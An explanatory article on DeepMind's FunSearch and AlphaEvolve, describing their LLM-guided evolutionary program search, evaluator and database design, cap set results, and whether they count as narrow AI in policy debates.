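# FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: language-model-guided evolutionary search, and whether it counts as narrow AI

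## What FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are, and the question they raise

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are AI systems that Google DeepMind built to discover algorithms and mathematical constructions. In both, a language model proposes changes to a computer program, a second program runs and scores the result, and the best-scoring programs become the starting point for the next round of proposals. DeepMind published FunSearch in December 2023 and AlphaEvolve in May 2025. Together they have set records in combinatorics, found a procedure for multiplying certain matrices that needs fewer multiplications than the previous best, and produced a scheduling rule that now runs in Google's data centers.

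FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are hard to classify. Each run has a single task, which the user defines in code. But AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, a family of language models that also answers questions, summarizes documents and writes software for the general public. Whether such a combination counts as narrow AI, meaning AI limited to a small range of tasks, matters to a current debate about which kinds of AI people should keep building.

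### Language models and their errors

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code that produces text or code in reply to a prompt. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which are set by training on examples. Earlier AI systems mostly did the one job their designers trained them for. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes how this changed with models such as GPT-3, which could do basic translation, arithmetic and question answering, and with successors that can often do a new task without further training. A language model that can do many unrelated tasks is a general model.

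Language models regularly produce statements that look right but are wrong, which researchers call hallucinations or confabulations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces them to two causes. The first is statistical. When nothing in the training data separates a true statement from a false one, a model will produce some false ones. An obscure person's date of birth follows no pattern, for example, so a wrong date looks as plausible as the right one. The second cause is grading. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests are therefore rewarding guesswork.

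This is a serious defect for research, because the training data contain no accepted answer to an open problem. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), the FunSearch paper, starts from the observation that models asked for new solutions tended either to confabulate or to get no further than existing results.

### Problems that are hard to solve and easy to check

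They got around this by picking problems where a computer can check the answer. One of their examples is the maximum independent set problem, which is like taking 100 party guests and finding the largest group in which no two people have met. There are 2^100 possible groups, roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros, so no computer can try them all. But given a group of 20, a computer only has to check 190 pairs to confirm that they are all strangers.

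Checking a proposed group takes polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of guests. Nobody has a polynomial-time method for finding the largest group, and most researchers believe that none exists. The same gap between checking and finding is shared by a large class of problems, the NP-complete problems and their optimization versions, which includes many practical questions about scheduling, routing and packing.

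The check confirms that the 20 guests are strangers to one another and gives the group a score of 20, but it does not rule out a group of 21. A check of this kind can therefore rank candidates and verify a new record without showing that the record is the best possible. Much of what the two systems have contributed to mathematics consists of such records. For instance, AlphaEvolve found a way to place 593 equal spheres around a central one in 11-dimensional space so that all of them touch it and none overlap. This proves that at least 593 spheres fit, but not that 593 is the maximum.

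The user writes the evaluator, a program that runs each candidate program and returns one or more numerical scores. If a candidate crashes, runs too long or gives an invalid output, FunSearch discards it, so the language model's mistake wastes only a little computing time. A model that is wrong most of the time can therefore still be useful, provided that it is occasionally right and the evaluator can detect when it is.

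### Evolutionary search and genetic programming

Evolutionary search is an old way to generate candidates, loosely modeled on natural selection. The computer keeps a population of candidates, varies the better ones, scores the offspring and discards the worse ones. It usually varies them by mutation, which alters one candidate, or crossover, which combines parts of two. The scores must be graded rather than just pass or fail, because the method depends on detecting small differences between candidates that all fail.

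When the candidates are computer programs, the method is called genetic programming. Its practitioners had to write the rules of mutation by hand. A rule might allow the computer to replace a plus sign with a multiplication sign, or to swap one branch of a formula for another. Romera-Paredes and colleagues point out that choosing a good set of rules is difficult, differs from problem to problem, and takes prior knowledge of what a solution might look like. The mutations are typically random, and a random edit to a working program seldom improves it.

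In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a language model does this job. The model has learned common patterns and routines from vast amounts of human-written code, and its prompt includes earlier programs to build on, so its edits tend to be more sensible than random ones. The rest of the older method is almost unchanged. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a study that applied AlphaEvolve to many mathematical problems, describes it as a population of programs with two main components: a language model that mutates the better programs, and an evaluator that serves as the fitness function, or scoring rule.

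Both halves of the combination existed before 2023. Genetic programming had produced rules for online bin packing, the problem of putting items of various sizes into as few bins as possible as they arrive, and some of those rules matched or beat a standard method. Other groups had used language models to mutate code, for example to design simulated robots that travel as far as they can over rough ground. Romera-Paredes and colleagues claimed the discovery of results on established open problems as their new contribution. They argued that beating the best published result is a clear sign that the system did not simply retrieve its answer from the training data. This is a good argument about the finished result, but the ingredients may well come from the training data, since drawing on that data is a main reason to use a language model.

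### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

*Nature* published the FunSearch paper on 14 December 2023. FunSearch, short for searching in the function space, looks for a function, a short piece of code that generates a solution, while most computer searches look for the solution itself. Its language model was Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 with extra training on code, and the team did not train it on the problems it was used to solve. The results took on the order of a million samples from the model. The two main test cases were online bin packing and the cap set problem, a question in pure mathematics about large sets of points with no three in a line.

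In December 2024, DeepMind added an update on the system's use in programming contests to *FunSearch* (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023), its plain-language account of the system. According to the update, generalist models had improved enough that code-specialized ones were no longer needed, and the team could build on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The language model inside the system therefore became more general, while the way of setting a task changed little.

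AlphaEvolve followed on 14 May 2025. Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), presents it as a step from evolving single functions to evolving entire codebases. It uses two Gemini models, a fast one (Flash) to try many ideas and a stronger one (Pro) for better suggestions. The team tested it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in roughly 75% of cases and found a better one in 20%. The accompanying white paper, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), also reports uses inside Google: a scheduling method for data centers, a simplified circuit for its AI chips, and faster training of the language model that AlphaEvolve runs on.

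At first, people outside the company could check little of this. In Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, reprinted from a *Nature* news report published on launch day, Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, advised treating the results with some skepticism until a wider community had tested the system. The computer scientist Ernest Davis noted that DeepMind had made FunSearch available to researchers, but not yet AlphaEvolve. Other developers soon wrote similar open-source systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve.

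AlphaEvolve's uses have since widened. Google DeepMind's one-year report of 7 May, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), lists work on electricity grids, quantum circuits, the prediction of natural disasters and DNA sequencing, where the system helped to cut one type of error by 30%. These are the company's own figures, and it had every reason to pick flattering ones. The report describes AlphaEvolve as fast becoming a "versatile, general-purpose system". On 9 July 2026 Google put it on general sale through its cloud service. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) says that customers must supply an evaluator and a starting program with the parts that may change marked out. The retailer Coolblue used AlphaEvolve to improve a sales forecast, and the software company JetBrains used it to speed up its programming tools. Google Cloud's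 documentation page *Overview of AlphaEvolve* now lists FunSearch as "legacy".

### The contrast with AlphaFold

DeepMind designed and trained AlphaFold, its best-known scientific AI system, for one purpose, which is to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Finding a shape by experiment can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026), an essay by the head of DeepMind's science program, explains that the problem suited AI because it had a vast space of possible shapes, a clear measure of success, and many known structures from decades of laboratory work to train on. The second version of AlphaFold, described in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), reached atomic-level accuracy. Unlike AlphaEvolve, AlphaFold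 cannot be applied to scheduling computing jobs or arranging spheres in 11 dimensions.

*Quo Vadis?* (2026), a survey of AI in science, treats AlphaFold as a prominent example of specialized scientific AI and notes that most scientific uses of AI before language models were specialized in this way. When AlphaEvolve appeared, Mario Krenn, a physicist who leads a research group on AI scientists at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, told *Nature* (in a report reprinted by *Scientific American*) that most successful applications until then had used a learning algorithm that people had crafted for the task, whereas AlphaEvolve is general-purpose. In 2022, DeepMind had described AlphaTensor, a system built only to find matrix multiplication algorithms. Three years later, AlphaEvolve outdid it on that problem.

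However, AlphaEvolve needs somebody to give it an evaluator, and then works on whatever that evaluator scores. Simon Frieder, a mathematician and AI researcher at Oxford, expected it to apply only to the "narrow slice" of tasks that people can pose as problems to solve through code. DeepMind's own descriptions do not settle whether it is narrow AI. The launch announcement calls AlphaEvolve an agent, a word for systems that choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. But Kohli's essay groups it with AlphaFold, then describes "agentic AI" as a newer generation that goes beyond narrow tasks.

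The classification matters because people are proposing to base policy on it. On 22 October 2025, Asia Times reported, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, released a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Hardin (2026), writing for the institute in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, described the alternative leading supporters had in mind as controllable AI tools for specific problems in fields such as health and energy.

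Advocates of this course point to narrow scientific systems as evidence that it would sacrifice little. The institute's director, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, argues in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* that some of the most capable AI systems are narrow, and notes that AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation behind the language model GPT-4. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also argues that safe and narrow systems can do scientific research. AlphaFold fits that argument well. If AlphaEvolve is narrow in the same sense, its record in mathematics and engineering strengthens the case. If its results depend on a general model like Gemini, they are weaker evidence, and anyone who cites them has to say whether such models would still be permitted.

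## How the search loop works

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both repeatedly propose, score and select programs, but they carry out each step differently. This section starts with FunSearch because it is simpler and DeepMind has published its full procedure.

### What a FunSearch user writes

In the eight-dimensional cap set problem, for example, each point has eight coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 3^8 = 6,561 points. The aim is to choose as many as possible with no three in a line. The user writes a skeleton that builds such a set greedily, going through the points in order of priority and adding each one unless it would complete a line with two points already in the set. The function `priority` determines the order by giving every point a number. The evaluator counts the points in the finished set, and this count is the score.

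FunSearch changes only the priority function. The user supplies a first version, which can simply give every point the same number. Because the skeleton skips any point that would complete a line, every priority function that runs properly produces a valid set. A bad priority function from the language model therefore produces a small set, which the evaluator can still rank against other small sets.

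The skeleton also contains much human judgment. The user has already chosen to build the set greedily, so the language model only has to determine which points to try first.

### One cycle of FunSearch

FunSearch begins by putting two earlier priority functions from its database into a prompt, with the lower-scoring one first. It renames them `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`, then adds only the opening line of a third function, `priority_v2`. The order matters because a code model continues the text it receives, and when the second version is better than the first, a plausible continuation is a third that improves on both.

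The model writes four candidates for each prompt. Each candidate goes to a randomly chosen evaluator, which runs it in a sandbox, a closed environment without internet access. Romera-Paredes and colleagues allowed each run 30 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory for cap sets, and five minutes for bin packing. The evaluator rejects programs that fail to run properly. It also rejects any that call an earlier version of the function, since these could earn that version's score without adding anything. A candidate that passes at least one test goes into the database and can be used in later prompts.

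Fifteen copies of the language model and 140 evaluators do this work in parallel. One of the team's larger searches involved about two million programs. The team estimated that repeating it with the open model StarCoder would take two days on 15 graphics processors and five servers and cost $800 to $1,400.

### Islands, clusters and temperature

If FunSearch always built on the best program so far, it would soon produce small variations on a single idea. Evolutionary search in general has this problem. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, explain that most such methods rely on changes to good solutions leading to better ones. This approach fails when the route to a much better solution passes through worse ones.

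FunSearch keeps ten separate populations of programs, known as islands. Each prompt draws on one randomly chosen island, and the new programs go back to that island, so the islands develop separately. Every four hours, FunSearch ranks the islands by their best program, wipes the worst five, and restarts each with a copy of the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. Programs spread between islands only at these resets, which gives an unusual approach a few hours to develop before it has to compete with the best programs from other islands.

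Within an island, FunSearch groups programs into clusters. Two programs share a cluster if they get identical scores on every test input, often because they do the same thing in slightly different code. FunSearch first picks a cluster and then a program inside it. Without this step, it would pick from a hundred near-copies of one decent program far more often than it would pick a single program that works differently.

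The probability of picking cluster *i*, whose score is *s_i*, follows this formula:

```
P(i) = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

T = T0 · (1 − (n mod N) / N)
```

The sum runs over all clusters on the island. *T* is the temperature, and lowering it makes the formula favor high scores more strongly. The number of programs stored on the island so far is *n*, and *n* mod *N* is the remainder after dividing *n* by *N*. Romera-Paredes and colleagues set *T0* to 0.1 and *N* to 30,000, so the temperature starts at 0.1, falls steadily towards zero as programs accumulate, and jumps back to 0.1 at every 30,000th program.

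If one cluster scores 0.1 points more than another, FunSearch is about 2.7 times as likely to pick the better one at the start, 7.4 times as likely after 15,000 programs, and about 22,000 times as likely after 27,000. Within the island, FunSearch alternates between sampling a range of programs and concentrating on the best ones.

When scores are whole numbers, however, as they are for cap sets, FunSearch picks the top cluster almost every time. Even at the highest temperature, a one-point lead makes a cluster 22,000 times as likely to be picked as the next one. On such problems, most of the variety has to come from the islands and from differences between programs in the top cluster.

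Within a cluster, FunSearch mildly favors shorter programs. In DeepMind's code for this part of the system, *program_database.py* (2023), the shortest program in a cluster is at most 2.7 times as likely to be selected as the longest, and about 1.6 times as likely if the longest is twice its length.

### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

An AlphaEvolve user can start from existing software. Special comments mark the beginning and end of each block that the system may rewrite, and the code outside the blocks serves as the skeleton. A program can have several such blocks. The starting version must run, but it can be as crude as one-line functions that return a constant. The user must define the scores so that higher is always better.

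Google DeepMind's white paper gives the main loop in six lines of code. In plain words, they are:

```
parent, examples  ←  pick programs from the database
prompt            ←  combine the parent and the examples
edit              ←  language model's reply to the prompt
child             ←  parent with the edit applied
scores            ←  result of running the evaluator on the child
add the child and its scores to the database
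```

The parent is the program to be improved, and the examples are other programs whose ideas the model may borrow. Many cycles run at once, so a slow evaluation does not delay the other cycles.

The white paper illustrates a cycle with a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt contains an earlier version with 79.6% accuracy, the current version with 86.2%, and a request for a new idea. The model outputs a paragraph of reasoning and two edits. One increases the number of blocks in the neural network from three to six. The other changes the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's values during training.

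Each edit lists the exact lines to find in the parent program and the lines to replace them with. Programmers call a set of these edits a diff. It lets the model change a few lines of a long program without retyping the rest. For very short programs, the user can have the model rewrite the whole block instead.

The prompt can also include background material such as equations, written advice or research papers. AlphaEvolve can vary the prompt by filling parts of a template with alternatives from a list the user provides. It can also use the language model to write better instructions, storing them in a second database and evolving them alongside the programs.

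The 2025 version divided the work between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, customers of the commercial service can also combine up to two models and set each one's share of the calls. Google changed the default model three times between June and October 2026, most recently to Gemini 4 Argon. AlphaEvolve can therefore adopt a new general model without a redesign.

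### Scoring the candidates

AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing time, spread over many machines, to test a single program. To avoid wasting that time on poor candidates, the user can arrange the tests in stages of increasing difficulty. Each program first runs on a small scale, which exposes outright faults, and goes on to the next stage only if its results so far are promising enough.

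AlphaEvolve can work with several scores at once, such as speed and accuracy. Google DeepMind reports that extra scores often improve the results even when the user cares about only one. It suggests this may be because programs that excel by different standards tend to work in different ways, so a prompt containing several of them gives the model more varied material.

In the commercial version, AlphaEvolve can pick parents from the Pareto frontier. A program is on this frontier if no other program is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. A very fast but slightly inaccurate program can therefore stay in use alongside a slow, accurate one. Google Cloud recommends three to five scores, because the comparison works less well with more. It also recommends continuous scores rather than pass or fail.

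AlphaEvolve's evaluator can return short written remarks as well as numbers, for instance that a program passed its tests but ran 3% slower on a large dataset. These remarks help the model with later attempts. FunSearch's prompts contained only earlier programs, so its model had much less information to use.

Some qualities, such as the simplicity of a program, are hard to express in a formula. AlphaEvolve can use a language model to grade these, but this introduces the language model's errors into a step that otherwise excludes them.

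Google supplies its customers with every part of the loop except the evaluator. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* lists the language models, the program database, the component that builds the prompts, and the code that connects them.

### How MAP-Elites keeps the database varied

AlphaEvolve's database combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune designed to find the best solution of each type as well as the best overall. In their example, a user who wants to design a fast robot chooses speed as the measure of performance and, say, height and weight as the features of interest. Dividing each feature into ranges produces a grid, with one cell for tall, heavy robots, another for tall, light ones, and so on.

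The algorithm begins with random designs. It puts each in the cell that matches its height and weight and keeps only the fastest robot in each cell. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a modified copy of its robot.
2. Measure the new robot's speed, height and weight.
3. Put it in the matching cell if that cell is empty or its present occupant is slower. Otherwise, discard it.

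A tall, heavy robot competes only with other tall, heavy robots, so it can survive even if light robots are much faster. Keeping it is useful because a later change may turn it into an excellent robot of another type. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which searching all the cells together gave better solutions in each cell than searching each cell separately.

For programs, the features might be the length of the code or how much it differs from the rest of the population. DeepMind has not said which features AlphaEvolve uses or exactly how it combines the grid with the islands. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, combines them. Each island has its own grid, and a new program joins its parent's island, where it competes for a cell. OpenEvolve occasionally copies a few of the best programs to neighboring islands,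 where they have to win a cell in the same way.

Wang and colleagues raised the database limit in their own system from 70 programs to 10,000. They found that a larger database gave better final results when they ran the search for longer.

### The two systems side by side

Google DeepMind published the following comparison of the two systems' typical behavior.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
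| What evolves | A single function | An entire code file |
| Length of evolved code | Up to 10–20 lines | Up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | Any |
| Time to evaluate a program | At most 20 minutes on one CPU | Hours, in parallel, on specialized chips |
| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Language models | Small; larger ones brought no benefit | The most capable available; these do help |
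| Content of the prompt | Earlier programs only | Earlier programs, background and feedback |
| Scores | One | Several at once |

The more programs a search has to test, the faster each evaluation needs to be for the search to finish in a reasonable time. Evaluating a million programs at 30 seconds each would take FunSearch's 140 evaluators two and a half days. At 20 minutes each, it would take more than three months. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of candidates, so each evaluation can take hours. Some evaluations train a neural network to test whether a change to the training code helps.

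For the commercial service, Google Cloud recommends at most 50 files and 4,000 to 5,000 lines of code per program, including the parts that stay fixed. A run generates 100 programs by default, and customers can request up to 100,000.

### Solutions, constructors and search programs

AlphaEvolve always changes text, usually code, and the user decides how that text relates to the answer. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* illustrates the options with a problem about graphs, which are networks of dots and connecting lines. The task is to draw as many lines as possible between 50 dots without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. The best answer, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has 175 lines.

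The most direct approach is to evolve the solution itself. If the solution is a graph, for example, a traditional search method starts with a random one, adds or removes one edge at a time, and keeps the changes that improve the score. AlphaEvolve can do something similar by editing the solution as text.

FunSearch instead evolves a program that constructs the solution. Calling a language model takes far more computation than adding a line to a graph, so a search among programs may examine thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates. When scoring takes little computation, the older methods can do better by testing many more candidates.

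To get around this, AlphaEvolve can evolve a program that searches for the solution. The mathematical study calls this search mode. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to find the best graph it can, and the program's score is the score of that graph. A single call to the language model can then lead to a search through millions of graphs that takes little compute. The study used search mode by default when the goal was only to find a good construction, not to understand how the program reached it.

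Each new search program starts from the best construction found so far and is scored on how well it improves on it. This tends to favor programs that make large changes early in a run and programs that make fine adjustments later, when the construction is nearly perfect. The final record often comes from a chain of programs, and the last one may not be able to reproduce it from scratch. The programs are hard to interpret, but mathematicians can still study the construction they found.

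In search mode, the language model provides the search method, and ordinary computation uses it to find the object. Wang and colleagues reused a prompt of this kind from the study. The task was to find a list of numbers that makes a certain formula as small as possible. The prompt allowed any search method and 1,000 seconds of running time, and a program that returned nothing by then scored minus infinity.

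AlphaEvolve can also evolve solutions and search programs together, so that each search program suits the solution it has to improve. Google DeepMind found that different problems need different approaches.

### Constructions for every size

A record solution for 50 dots is little help in solving the problem for 51. In the mathematical study's "generalizer mode", the user therefore asks for a program that works for every size, and the evaluator tests it on a range of sizes. The hope is that the model will find a pattern in the solutions for small cases and turn it into a general rule.

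One example is the problem of finding the smallest possible Kakeya set, a set of points that contains a complete line in every direction. The points lie in a three-dimensional grid with *p* points along each side, where *p* is prime, and a line that leaves the grid on one side comes back in on the other. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes how the team scored each program by the average size of its sets, relative to the size of the grid, for many large values of *p*.

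AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most *p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8 points for every prime *p* that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For *p* = 13, this gives 697 of the 2,197 points in the grid. The improvement is slight because the two largest terms match the best earlier result, but the construction covers infinitely many primes.

The evaluator alone could not have proved this, because it can test only a finite number of primes. Two other Google DeepMind AI systems supplied the proof. Deep Think worked out the formula and an argument for it, and AlphaProof translated the argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The proof for a similar construction in four dimensions was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

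The researchers got better general rules when they showed AlphaEvolve earlier solutions only for small problem sizes. Having less information seemed to encourage more fundamental ideas. Including a family of related problems in a single run also helped, since a method that does well on one is often a good starting point for the others.

### Why searching among programs favors structure

Searching among programs affects what kind of object the search is likely to find. In one problem, messages are sent over a noisy channel using nine symbols arranged in a ring, and the receiver may confuse neighboring symbols. The goal is to choose as many seven-symbol messages as possible such that the receiver never mistakes one for another. The largest known set has 26,244 messages. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that FunSearch matched this size with a priority function only a couple of lines long.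 The same function also matched the best known results for messages of three, four, five and six symbols.

A program of a couple of lines can describe very few of the possible sets. There are 9^7 = 4,782,969 messages of seven symbols, and the number of ways to choose a set of them has more than 1.4 million digits. A keyboard with 100 characters can produce only 10^600 different texts of 300 characters. Restricting the search to short programs helps greatly if the good sets are among the few they can describe, and hinders it otherwise.

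*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* gives a reason to expect the former. Many of the best mathematical objects, including the Hoffman–Singleton graph, can be described in short, elegant code. Several different programs may produce the same object, so the search has more than one way to reach it. The mediocre objects on which an ordinary search gets stuck may not correspond to any simple program, so a search among programs would tend to avoid them. The study offers this as a possibility and does not test it directly.

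FunSearch's results on admissible sets, collections of vectors that mathematicians use to build large cap sets, give some evidence that it tends to find symmetric solutions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran FunSearch five times on one such problem without asking for symmetry. Three runs found a set of the full size, and all three sets were symmetric, although fewer than 1% of full-size sets are. If FunSearch had picked full-size sets at random, the chance that all three would be symmetric would have been less than one in a million. FunSearch mildly favors shorter programs, which probably contributed, since a symmetric set takes less code to describe.

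The team also compared FunSearch with a SAT solver, a standard tool that looks for a valid combination of values for many yes-or-no variables. They ran 1,024 copies of the solver in parallel for at least 50 hours each. Without hand-made hints, the solver found a solution to only the smallest of five admissible-set problems. FunSearch solved four, and solved the fifth after the researchers restricted it to symmetric sets. They credit this partly to searching among programs, but the comparison does not separate that effect from those of the skeleton and the language model.

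Structure is not always an advantage. One of AlphaEvolve's test problems was to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve found a symmetric arrangement with a sum of 2.63586. Wang and colleagues later found a slightly better, asymmetric one with a sum of 2.63598.

Google DeepMind suspects that evolving a constructor works better when the best solution is highly symmetric, and that evolving a search program works better when it is not. On an open problem, the user has to choose between the two approaches without knowing what the best solution looks like.

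## Cap sets: what FunSearch found and what people added

The best-documented FunSearch results are on the cap set problem. FunSearch's developers published the skeletons, the evolved code and an account of how they made sense of that code, so readers can tell roughly what the search found and what people added.

A cap set is a set of vectors with entries 0, 1 or 2 in which no three different vectors add up to zero modulo 3. Adding modulo 3 means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 3, so 1 + 2 = 0 and 2 + 2 = 1. Three entries add up to zero exactly when they are all equal or all different. The vectors 01, 11 and 21, for example, cannot all belong to a cap set, because their first entries are all different and their second entries are all equal. Three different vectors that add up to zero form a line. The card game Set uses the four-dimensional version. Each card has four features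 with three possible values each, and players look for lines. At most 20 cards can be on the table without a line among them.

### The greedy skeleton by hand

If the priority function gives every point the same number, FunSearch's skeleton goes through the points in dictionary order.

| Point | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | Add | The set is empty |
| 01 | Add | Two points cannot form a line |
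| 02 | Skip | Forms a line with 00 and 01 |
| 10 | Add | Completes no line |
| 11 | Add | Completes no line |
| 12 | Skip | Forms a line with 10 and 11 |
| 20 | Skip | Forms a line with 00 and 10 |
| 21 | Skip | Forms a line with 01 and 11 |
| 22 | Skip | Forms a line with 00 and 11 |

The result is 00, 01, 10 and 11. A cap set in two dimensions can have at most four points, so even the simplest priority function is optimal here.

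In *n* dimensions, the same rule picks exactly the vectors that contain no 2. Three vectors made of 0s and 1s can't have three different entries in the same position, so they form a line only if they are identical, and the skeleton never skips a vector of this kind. If a vector does contain a 2, changing all its 2s to 0s gives a second vector, and changing them all to 1s gives a third. Those two come earlier in dictionary order and are already in the set. They form a line with the original vector, so the skeleton skips it.

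There are 2^*n* vectors without a 2. In three dimensions that is 8 vectors, while the largest possible cap set has 9. In eight dimensions it is 256, and mathematicians already knew of a cap set with 496.

A better priority function closes the gap in three dimensions. *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, 2026) starts from the nine points (*a*, *b*, *a*² + *b*²), with the sum taken modulo 3. These are 000, 011, 021, 101, 112, 122, 201, 212 and 222, and no three of them form a line. A one-line function that gives these points priority 1 and all others 0 makes the skeleton take all nine. FunSearch has to find rules like this in dimensions where the best set is unknown.

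The priority function fixes the order of all the points in advance, regardless of which are already in the set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues were surprised that such a simple class of programs works so well. They also tried functions that took the current set into account, but got no better results.

### 512 points in eight dimensions

Mathematicians know the exact maximum size of a cap set only up to six dimensions, where it is 112 points. In eight dimensions, the previous record of 496 came from a complicated combination of smaller cap sets. FunSearch started from a constant priority function, with no instructions for combining cap sets, and found a cap set with 512 points. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that only four of 140 runs reached that size. In nine dimensions, FunSearch matched the existing record of 1,082.

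The researchers then tried to understand the new set. Their first clue was the order in which the skeleton had added the vectors. The first 128 had no zeros, the next 256 had four nonzero entries each, and the last 128 had five. A cap set has no inherent order, so the 512 vectors alone might not have shown this pattern.

But there are 256 eight-dimensional vectors without zeros, and the set contained only half of them. To find out which half, the researchers looked at the code again. The priority of a vector depended heavily on whether its second entry equaled its last, its third equaled the second from last, and its fourth equaled the third from last. They called these matches reflections. The set contained exactly the vectors without zeros that have at least two reflections. After adding some conditions for the other 384 vectors, they could write down the whole set without running the search.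 The result resembled the Hill cap, the optimal 112-point set in six dimensions.

According to a retrospective on the project in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), it was not clear beforehand that optimal cap sets have short descriptions. Searching for short programs was therefore a gamble.

### Growth rates and admissible sets

Mathematicians care more about how fast the largest cap set grows as the dimension increases than about its size in any one dimension. If *c_n* is the size of the largest cap set in *n* dimensions, the capacity is the number that *c_n*^(1/*n*) approaches as *n* grows. A capacity of 2.2 would mean that the maximum size grows roughly like 2.2^*n*.

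Any single cap set gives a lower bound on the capacity. Writing each vector of one cap set next to each vector of another produces a cap set whose size is the product of the two sizes. Repeating this with one set of *s* points in *n* dimensions gives a growth rate of *s*^(1/*n*), which is 112^(1/6), or about 2.196, for the Hill cap and only about 2.181 for FunSearch's 512-point set. The eight-dimensional record therefore did not improve the lower bound. Hametner and Tyrrell (2026) have since proved in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* that no single cap set gives the best possible bound by this method alone.

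A more flexible way of combining small sets gives better bounds. It uses an admissible set as a list of instructions. Each instruction is a vector of 0s, 1s and 2s, where each digit stands for one of three small cap sets, *A*0, *A*1 and *A*2. The instruction 0120 means taking a point from *A*0, one from *A*1, one from *A*2 and another from *A*0, then joining their coordinates in that order. Following every instruction with every possible choice of points gives the large set.

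Three points from the small sets must never add up to zero if one comes from each set, or if two come from *A*0 and one from either of the others. To make use of this condition, the admissible set must have, for any three different instructions, a position where their entries are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2, in some order. All the instructions must also have the same number of nonzero entries, and no two may have them in the same positions. These two requirements rule out lines with two points from the same instruction.

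Lu illustrates the idea with a small example in which *A*0 contains only the number 0, *A*1 contains 1 and 2, and the instructions are 001, 010 and 100. These give the six points 001, 002, 010, 020, 100 and 200. If three points come from three different instructions, every position has two zeros and one nonzero entry, so the points cannot add up to zero.

An admissible set is full-size if it has one instruction for every choice of nonzero positions. For example, the full-size set I(12, 7) has instructions of length 12 with seven nonzero entries. There are 792 ways to choose seven positions out of 12, so the set has 792 instructions.

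*Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) traces the lower bound from 2.2173, which Yves Edel published in 2004, to 2.2180. Tyrrell obtained the second figure in *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (2022) by using a SAT solver to find I(11, 7). FunSearch found I(12, 7), which raised the bound to 2.2184.

Tyrrell had not expected much from further searches of this kind. Even if every full-size admissible set existed, the six-dimensional cap sets in Tyrrell's construction could give at most 2.233. Tyrrell conjectured that they all existed, but Pebody (2024), in *Admissible sets do not exist for all parameters*, proved that there are only finitely many outside a few simple, known families.

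### The symmetry in the code

The priority function that produced I(12, 7) contains strange constants such as 0.9 and 0.98, and its purpose is not obvious. The researchers read it and noticed that it handled the 12 positions in four groups of three (positions 0, 4 and 8, then 1, 5 and 9, and so on). Rotating the three entries within a group did not change a vector's priority.

To see the pattern more clearly, they ran FunSearch again with a different score. The new score still rewarded large sets, but it subtracted a millionth of a point for each excluded vector that had a higher priority than some member of the set. This favored functions that describe the set directly and leave less for the skeleton to filter out. The resulting function was longer, but its structure was easier to see.

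A symmetric priority function does not guarantee a symmetric set, because the skeleton could skip one vector and keep a rotated copy of it. The researchers checked the set and found that it was symmetric too. They guessed that large symmetric sets might exist in other dimensions, so they rewrote the skeleton to build only symmetric sets.

This made the search much smaller. If a symmetric set contains a vector, it also contains every vector made by rotating that vector's groups, so the skeleton only needs one vector from each family. Each group of three entries then has seven usable forms instead of 27. For vectors of length 24, the number of candidates falls from 3^24, about 282 billion, to 7^8, about 5.8 million. The rule on nonzero entries reduces both numbers further.

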